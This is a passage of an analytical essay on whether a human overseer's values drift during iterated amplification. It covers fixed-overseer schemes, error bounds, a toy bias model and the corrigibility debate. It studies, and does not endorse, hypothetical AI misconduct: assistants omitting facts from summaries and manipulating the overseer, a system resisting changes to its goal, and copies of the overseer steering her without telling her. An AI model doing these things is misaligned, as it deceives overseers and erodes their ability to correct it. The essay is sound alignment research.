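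The overseer must not recognise the old pages, or she may repeat her earlier verdicts to stay consistent, as one of Shankar and colleagues' participants did. Changing the place names and waiting several months would help. The method also can't test her standards on subjects that did not come up in round one, such as the simulated residents.

On those subjects, developers could compare veterans with newcomers. After the newcomers had a few weeks to settle in, both groups would judge the same late questions under the same instructions. If 70% of the veterans would allow a forecast in which simulated residents drown and only 40% of the newcomers would, the work may have hardened the veterans. But the veterans may also have learned something, or the people most troubled by such forecasts may have resigned. Developers could partly check whether resignations explain the gap by comparing the round-one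 verdicts of those who left and those who stayed. If the newcomers use similar AI systems at home, they may have drifted too, and the comparison would miss any drift the two groups share.

Neither method shows whether H has changed for the better. To find out, developers would need to know how often H is wrong, which raises again the objection under UK AISI's post about questions with no ground-truth answers. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of people who check identity documents, points out the same problem in security work, where a screener would be unnecessary if anyone knew whether the screener's decisions were right.

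The reply was to compare H's verdicts with those of a slower, more expert team, and how much this reveals depends on how reliable the team is. Let m be the share of questions on which H and the team disagree, and let δ be the share that the team gets wrong. H's error rate ε then satisfies

m − δ ≤ ε ≤ m + δ

If H and the team disagree on 6% of questions and the team is wrong on 2%, H is wrong on between 4% and 8%. But the team's error rate, δ, is unknown, and estimating it would take an even better team. Developers would also need to know the distribution of questions over which they are measuring errors, a difficulty acknowledged in the reply.

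Measuring H's error rate precisely also takes a long time. Even with a perfect team, we would need about 300 randomly chosen questions without a disagreement to be 95% confident that H errs on less than 1% of questions. At a week per question, one team would need almost six years.

The objection has less force against the reflection standard than against a moral truth independent of H, because a slow, well-informed review by H is an attempt to reach the reflection standard, not a substitute for a hidden answer. The review can show whether the official stands by what she decided in five minutes, though not whether the simulated residents suffer.

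Developers could give an overseer a day with independent experts to reconsider each of 200 fast verdicts from round one, and do the same for 200 from round nine. If she reversed 10 of the early verdicts and 30 of the later ones, that would be good evidence of a growing gap between her fast and considered judgments. A constant number of reversals would be weaker evidence that her standards had stayed the same, because if her values had changed, she might confirm every verdict that came from the change. The review should therefore include people who have never worked with the assistants, and take place before she learns how her answers affected the next system.

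## Whether a fixed overseer holds the system's values in place

People's standards can shift when they label data for months, so designers might try to hold H fixed. If a fixed H pulled the process back, premise 5 would be false. But a fixed H does this only if H's verdicts bring the system closer to the endorsed standard whenever it has moved away.

### Three ways to hold H fixed

HCH uses identical copies of H without memory, so nothing the river-basin official approved in round four can influence her in round nine. Nobody can copy a person like this, though developers could give new people the same briefing in every round. The copies would also have little time. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in a critique of Christiano's scheme, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2018, that as he understood the scheme, each simulated person could work for only a day, because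 giving everyone a month would produce too few training examples. If the official needs a week to notice what is wrong with moving the villagers into a tower, her copies would not have enough time to notice it.

Another method is to train a model on H's early decisions and then use it, unchanged, in place of H. Yudkowsky thought that an exact imitation of a person would have that person's values, and he found this the most interesting part of Christiano's approach. He was less sure about inexact imitations. He would trust a model that behaved just like Christiano but slightly less cleverly, but he thought one that people merely couldn't tell from a human might do anything harmful that people fail to notice. He also argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku than one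 whose moves a scholar would mistake for his.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't plausible and said he doesn't rely on it. In his scheme, the model of H keeps learning from H's new decisions. If developers froze the model after round three, it would have to predict H's verdicts on pages unlike any it was trained on. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a 2025 essay, describes a similar weakness in a mind that seeks the approval of an imagined overseer. If the mind grows more intelligent but the imagined overseer doesn't become more detailed, the overseer can't handle complicated situations and is easy to trick.

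Dai proposed a third method, which he called a hybrid approach. The AI system's final goal would be whatever a group of idealised people, such as detailed computer simulations of human brains, concluded after reflection. They would live together in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, where powerful outsiders could not manipulate them and they would not face strange situations before they were ready. Simulating them would take far too much computing power, so designers would give the system a hint that it can serve this goal for now by learning from real people. If the real people later became corrupted, the system might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out the idealised group's conclusions itself.

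The newsletter writer who discussed this with Dai at first trusted real people in a situation more than idealised people reasoning about it from a distance. He withdrew this objection when he learned that the idealised people could seek out new experiences at their own pace. Other objections remain. One participant pointed out that the idealised people might be inaccurate predictions of real ones, or might stay sane for only an hour, and that they would be as vulnerable as anyone else outside their safe environment. Christiano mentioned others' objections that the idealised people might conclude they are living in a simulation and change their behaviour, or might look after their own interests instead of those of the people they represent.

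Dai's proposal also has a serious drawback. He wanted the system to resist any attempt by real people to change its final goal, because they might be corrupted in a way it couldn't yet detect. But the system could not reliably distinguish a corrupted official from a sensible one who has found a mistake in how the designers defined the idealised group, so it would resist both.

The three methods would affect the four kinds of drift differently:

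| What stays fixed | Extrapolation error | Corruption | Carry-over change | Composite drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies without memory | Remains | Remains, but ends with each session | Stops | Remains |
| A frozen model of H | Remains, and the model adds its own errors | Remains | Stops | Remains |
| Idealised people in a protected setting | May shrink, since they have time | Shrinks if the protection works | They may change, but in ways they choose | Depends on how they combine their answers |

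The first two methods reliably stop only carry-over change. Dai's method could do more. It fixes the people at the start and the conditions in which they think, but it still lets them change their verdicts.

### The case for an anchor

If each system supplied all the labels for the next, every system would copy its predecessor's mistakes and add some of its own. With a fixed H, the target in every round is what H decides. If the round-eight assistants have begun to undervalue a wetland, the official still values it as much as before. She can reject their plan, and the next system learns from the rejection. Her standards don't change, so no drift in them can accumulate over the rounds.

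A fixed H would also make testing more useful. If a page misleads the official today, it will always mislead her, so developers could keep a list of such pages and train the assistants to avoid them. A page that she judged well in round two would still be safe in round twelve. With ordinary employees, developers would have to keep repeating these tests.

### Reports from the previous system

The main weakness of this argument is that H doesn't see the plans directly. In the round that trains A[n+1], the verdict is H(xₙ), where xₙ is the page that copies of A[n] wrote. H stays the same, but the page changes in every round, and the system that H is supposed to correct writes it. If the round-eight assistants undervalue the wetland, they may also leave it out of the summary, and then the official wouldn't know there was a mistake to correct.

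*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* gives an example of how the assistants could take control of H's choices without anyone intending it. Suppose H asks several copies of the system for a plan and stops the others as soon as one produces a plan H likes. The next system learns to produce acceptable plans quickly. After a few more rounds, its copies may have become very good at manipulating H, and H has no way to fix this because the copies are the tools H would use to fix it.

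A constant H can make more mistakes when the mix of questions shifts towards ones H handles badly, even if every page is honest. Christiano writes in *Towards formalizing universality* that giving a person arbitrarily complex inputs is likely to lead to bad behaviour. He warns that even under low-bandwidth oversight, which limits those inputs, a team might behave badly in unusual cases without any member seeing anything strange.

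Yudkowsky raised a different problem, which would affect even a perfectly honest chain. He imagined a neural network that plays Go somewhat better the longer it runs. A developer trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first one reaches after 100 steps, lets it run on from there, and repeats the process. But the first network may stop improving, however long it runs, and the developer couldn't tell without the score of a finished game. Similarly, amplification can only take the system wherever H's own thinking leads. Christiano agreed, but didn't consider this a strong objection, because he thinks people "will eventually converge to good enough answers". The anchor's value depends more on which of them is right than on whether H stays the same. If human thinking about simulated minds converges on a mistake, a fixed H will lead the system to that mistake every time.

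A fixed H also doesn't guarantee that the copies will work well together. Yudkowsky compared the group to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. The room can answer in Chinese, but the person inside doesn't understand the conversation and couldn't even use it to order the food they like. Similarly, good people who each carry out one step of a calculation can't make the result good if none of them knows what it is for. Christiano replied that harmful behaviour results from particular pressures within a system, and that he plans to combine the copies without creating those pressures. He agreed that good people can carry out a harmful optimisation, and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would show whether his plan works.

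In another online discussion, a commenter suggested that groups of copies might settle into patterns that repair themselves, because people's ordinary reactions correct messages that depart slightly from the pattern. The commenter expected the most durable patterns to look like exaggerated human nature rather than flashing lights that brainwash viewers. For example, copies of a cautious official might keep asking each other for more safety studies and never reach a decision. Since H is fixed, it would not change in a way that broke the pattern, although developers could change the instructions.

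### A toy model of the anchor

A simple equation shows when a fixed H would limit drift. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let b(n) be the bias in the verdicts of round n, measured so that a bias of 1 would turn the official's firm rejection of a plan into firm approval. Let a be the weight she puts on her own independent judgment, and let e(n) be the new error she makes in that round. The rest of her verdict depends on the assistants' reports, which carry over the previous round's bias. Then

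b(n) = (1 − a)·b(n − 1) + e(n)

If a is 0.2 and e is always 0.02, the official removes a fifth of the old bias in each round and adds 0.02. The bias levels off at 0.10, because a fifth of 0.10 is 0.02. If a is 0, the official removes none of the old bias, and it rises by 0.02 in each round.

In the third case, a is 0.2 again, but the questions get harder and the new error grows with the round number, with e(n) = 0.02n. The official still removes a fifth of the old bias each round, but the total bias eventually rises by about 0.10 a round.

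| Case, starting with no bias | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.2, e = 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| a = 0, e = 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| a = 0.2, e = 0.02n | 0.23 | 0.64 | 1.60 |

By round 20, the official in the third case would firmly approve plans she ought to firmly reject, even though her values and habits have not changed since round one. An anchor therefore limits drift only if H's own errors stay limited. Premises 1 to 3 give reasons to expect those errors to grow, since late rounds bring unfamiliar questions and selection favours the questions H gets wrong.

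The weight a could also fall. When the assistants' reports were short, the official could open the tables behind them, but she can't check thousands of linked measures. With a constant error e, the bias levels off at e divided by a. If a drops from 0.2 to 0.05 while e stays at 0.02, the bias rises from 0.10 to 0.40.

She can't solve this by ignoring the reports. That would raise a to 1 and prevent any bias from carrying over, but she would have to judge each plan alone. If her new error rose to 0.50, she would do worse than with the reports, even though a is lower with them. She needs more independent information, for example from engineers who don't use the assistants. Developers could also have a saved system from round three write a second summary of a round-nine plan. The older system has accumulated bias over fewer rounds, though it may be too weak to understand the plan.

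If errors grow, the number of rounds also matters. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* is more favourable to a limited version of the scheme that stops at about A[10] and uses the system's abilities to work out what people value. In the third case, the bias is 0.64 after ten rounds and 1.60 after twenty. Even 0.64 is large for a system meant to help define human values, so the limited version would also need errors that grow more slowly than in the example.

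The equation treats bias as one number and assumes that the errors all point the same way. Nobody has measured a or e in a real run.

### The basin of attraction

Christiano's main defence against drift doesn't depend on a fixed H. In *Corrigibility*, he argues that a series of corrigible AI systems, each helping to build the next, is like a walk along the bottom of a ravine, whose sides guide the walker back after a small error, rather than along a balance beam, where any step could end in a fall. His reason is that even a system with only a rough idea of H's preferences tries to build successors that are closer to H. He calls the range of starting points from which this works a "basin of attraction".

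He applies the same argument to amplification. As copies of H and the assistants form more powerful groups, the groups' values may drift. But the groups will keep trying to correct the drift unless it destroys their corrigibility. Designers could then concentrate on preventing a few large failures and worry less about slight deviations.

A basin of attraction would make a long series of amplification steps much safer. A commenter on a debate between Armstrong and Christiano considered a chain with a 99.9% chance of staying safe at each step. If the steps are independent and any failure is permanent, the chain has about a 90% chance of surviving 100 steps and a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. Smaller steps may each be safer, but the chain then needs more of them. In a basin, later steps could repair most failures, so the risks wouldn't accumulate like this.

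By late 2018, Christiano was no longer as convinced that corrigibility is the right concept for what happens inside amplification, though he still thought it a good way to describe how the finished system should behave. He said this in the discussion where he distinguished overseers from users. The change is significant for this argument because the question of drift in H mostly concerns what happens inside amplification.

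Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, asks whose wishes a corrigible system should follow when a person's values are unclear or changing. In his example, an ageing billionaire asks his valet to bring the family photo albums to help him decide how to divide his money among his grandnephews. He can't look through every album, so the valet can influence the decision by choosing which photos to put on top. The billionaire may also be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, but be wrong about what he was like then. The valet could try to keep the present man in control, or the man he used to be, or the man he believes he used to be.

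Armstrong argues that a list of forbidden methods, such as lies and threats, isn't enough. If an AI system could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour of conversation, it wouldn't need the forbidden methods. The designers would have to compare what the person now believes with what the person ought to believe, which already requires a good account of human values. He still thinks weaker forms of corrigibility could help while people develop such an account.

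Christiano replied that the AI system's intentions are what matter, and suggested asking it, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If it said it wanted to make him believe something, he would tell it to stop, and a corrigible system would obey. If it gave a misleading answer, further questions would probably expose an inconsistency unless it kept up an elaborate set of lies. He thought this test would separate corrigible systems from deceptive ones, with no unclear cases in between. Armstrong objected that a valet could truthfully say he was helping the billionaire write his will without revealing anything about how he chose the photos.

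Rohin Shah, another participant, sided with Christiano. He thought the valet would be corrigible if he drew the billionaire's attention to charities' administrative costs because the billionaire is frugal, but not if he did it because focusing on those costs makes it easier for him to evaluate which charities are good. Shah admitted that the motive is hard to test for.

Dai's objection assumes that the system's motive is good. He imagined an AI system that openly offers to discuss whether its user should adopt a new value, lays out the arguments on both sides and answers every question honestly. But it gives some kinds of argument too much weight, and its efforts to be clear also make its arguments very convincing. The user adopts the wrong value, and the system still passes Christiano's test. If the system follows the user's original values, nothing in corrigibility brings the user back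 to them. If it follows the user's current values, it does move towards them, but the basin has shifted with those values, partly because of the system's own influence.

Christiano answered that the system should follow the current user, since this is the only way to have a basin at all. It should aim to change people's values only in ways they want, so that they do no worse than they would through ordinary reflection. He didn't expect any AI system to rule out moral error, though a corrigible one could be cautious about irreversible commitments, as people are. Dai replied that small errors about how people want their values to change could still "snowball" into large ones, and that he was asking only for a system as competent in moral philosophy as it is in science and persuasion. By the end of the exchange under *The limits of corrigibility*, they mostly agreed that corrigibility alone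 doesn't solve these problems, though Christiano considered them much less urgent than making systems corrigible.

He also doubted that AI would be unusually bad for people's values. Over the past few centuries, compulsory schooling, new kinds of work, weaker family ties and declining religious belief may have changed values in ways people didn't endorse, and he thought these changes were plausibly larger than those AI will cause. This is a reasonable point about society as a whole, but it is less reassuring about overseers. An official who reads the assistants' summaries all day is under a much more concentrated influence, and every later system learns from her verdicts.

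Yudkowsky doubts that the basin exists for very capable systems. He considers deference unnatural for an intelligent mind, and compares it to a firm belief that 51, which is 3 times 17, is prime. Someone could train a system to act as if 51 were prime, but the more the system learned and thought, the more its other knowledge would conflict with the belief. He expects trained deference to break down in the same way when a system becomes able to examine and rewrite its own thinking.

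Christiano replied to a version of this argument in *Corrigibility*. He expected a system to learn corrigibility as part of how it reasons, rather than as a separate principle it might later reconsider. He admitted that a system that learns corrigibility may still fail on unusual inputs, so corrigibility can't protect against such failures. He saw about an even chance that researchers can state a clear and useful concept of corrigibility in advance.

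*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests will reveal leaks and poor handling. Once the builders have fixed these problems, further tests teach them little about storms, and they need a theory of what waves and rust do to a ship. The paper argues that an AI system that wants to help can report the faults it notices but, like the developers, is mostly guessing about future conditions.

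A commenter asked why a system couldn't notice a problem as it emerged and warn the developers while it still wanted to help. The author agreed this could happen, but thought such changes are often too sudden or confused to catch. The suggestion seems more promising in iterated amplification than in a single large jump, because developers can make the rounds small. The assistants could report, for instance, that they are becoming less sure what the official would think of their plans. They would be less likely to report a change in the official herself, since they learn what she wants from her latest verdicts.

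More recent research treats corrigibility as something designers have to build. *Corrigibility Transformation*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, points out that many partly learned goals give an AI system a reason to avoid further changes to them. It proposes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without loss of performance. If the method works, systems would accept corrections more reliably, including mistaken ones, so the quality of the corrections would still depend on H.

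### The same person with vast resources

H may behave differently as part of a huge group even if H's values never change. In a discussion of HCH, one critic disputed the claim that a group made up of copies of H won't manipulate anyone if H wouldn't. The critic compared this to assuming that someone who wouldn't do something today still wouldn't do it with a trillion dollars. People's aims depend on what they can achieve, so a group with enormous abilities may pursue aims that H alone would never consider.

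The critic gave an extreme example in which H knows that the answer "42" will save the world and that any other answer will doom it. If someone asks H for the capital of France, H will answer "42" because H cares about the world, and a faithful imitation of H will do the same. In a less extreme case, the group might find that answering the official's question about levees would do a little good, but persuading her to ask about something else would do a thousand times as much. It might then steer her towards the better question without telling her.

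The essay that prompted this objection expressed hope for a modest research assistant that just works on whatever people ask. The critic replied that such an assistant would not faithfully imitate a person. If developers forbid every off-task answer, H may look for a permitted way to send the same message.

This objection weakens the case for a fixed H, but what it describes isn't always value drift. If the official would endorse the group's decision to steer her once she understood the reasons, the decision meets the reflection standard, even if she would have preferred to be asked first. It is drift if power changes what H is willing to do in ways H would reject on calm reflection, as many people suspect it does.

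The objection also matters more for HCH than for ordinary training. An employee who labels a plan works for a salary, under a supervisor, with little time and few resources. A system trained on such people's judgments may learn to behave like an employee even when it can do far more than one. It may also infer what those people would do with greater power. Developers could investigate this by asking H about cases with very high stakes and adding the answers to the training data, but people may not accurately predict how they would use great power.

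### Fixing moral mistakes in place

A fixed H would also preserve H's present moral mistakes. An overseer chosen in 1800 could have been careful, honest and well informed by the standards of the time and still have thought slavery acceptable. Keeping that person's judgment fixed to prevent drift would also have prevented the system from correcting this mistake. People today are probably making serious moral mistakes too. If arguments of the kind Dale and Saad discuss are sound, some of those mistakes may come from evolution and be very widely shared.

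A constant mistake can do more harm than drift. In the toy model's units, for the first 24 rounds, a constant bias of 0.5 is worse than a drift of 0.02 a round.

Memoryless copies would lose the overseer's moral progress. By round twelve, the official had come to think that the simulated residents of the basin might be able to suffer. A copy of her from before round one would again see them as rows in a table. Developers could give each copy a note explaining the argument, but then whoever writes the note can influence every verdict. If the assistants write it, the copies again depend on reports from the previous system.

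Whether H is good enough to keep also depends on who is judging, and when. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano discusses whether one can trust a question-answering system to know everything relevant that another process knows, and notes that the answer depends on what the judge knows. If Alice oversees a debate, he can't consider it fully informed unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows. Developers might reasonably approve of the official in the first year, but people who have studied simulated minds for another twenty years would know things she didn't, and would have good reason to stop trusting her on that subject.

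Dai's idealised people avoid some of this problem because they can change their minds. Developers could try a simpler version with real people by keeping H's instructions fixed for five rounds, then letting H and a group of outside experts review a sample of verdicts and propose changes. They would also save the old instructions and label the same questions under both versions to see what had changed. This would prevent gradual, unnoticed shifts and still allow the official to correct her view of the simulated residents. But the review can correct only mistakes that the reviewers can recognise, and if the experts have spent the same years as H reading the assistants' reports, they may approve the changes they were supposed to catch.
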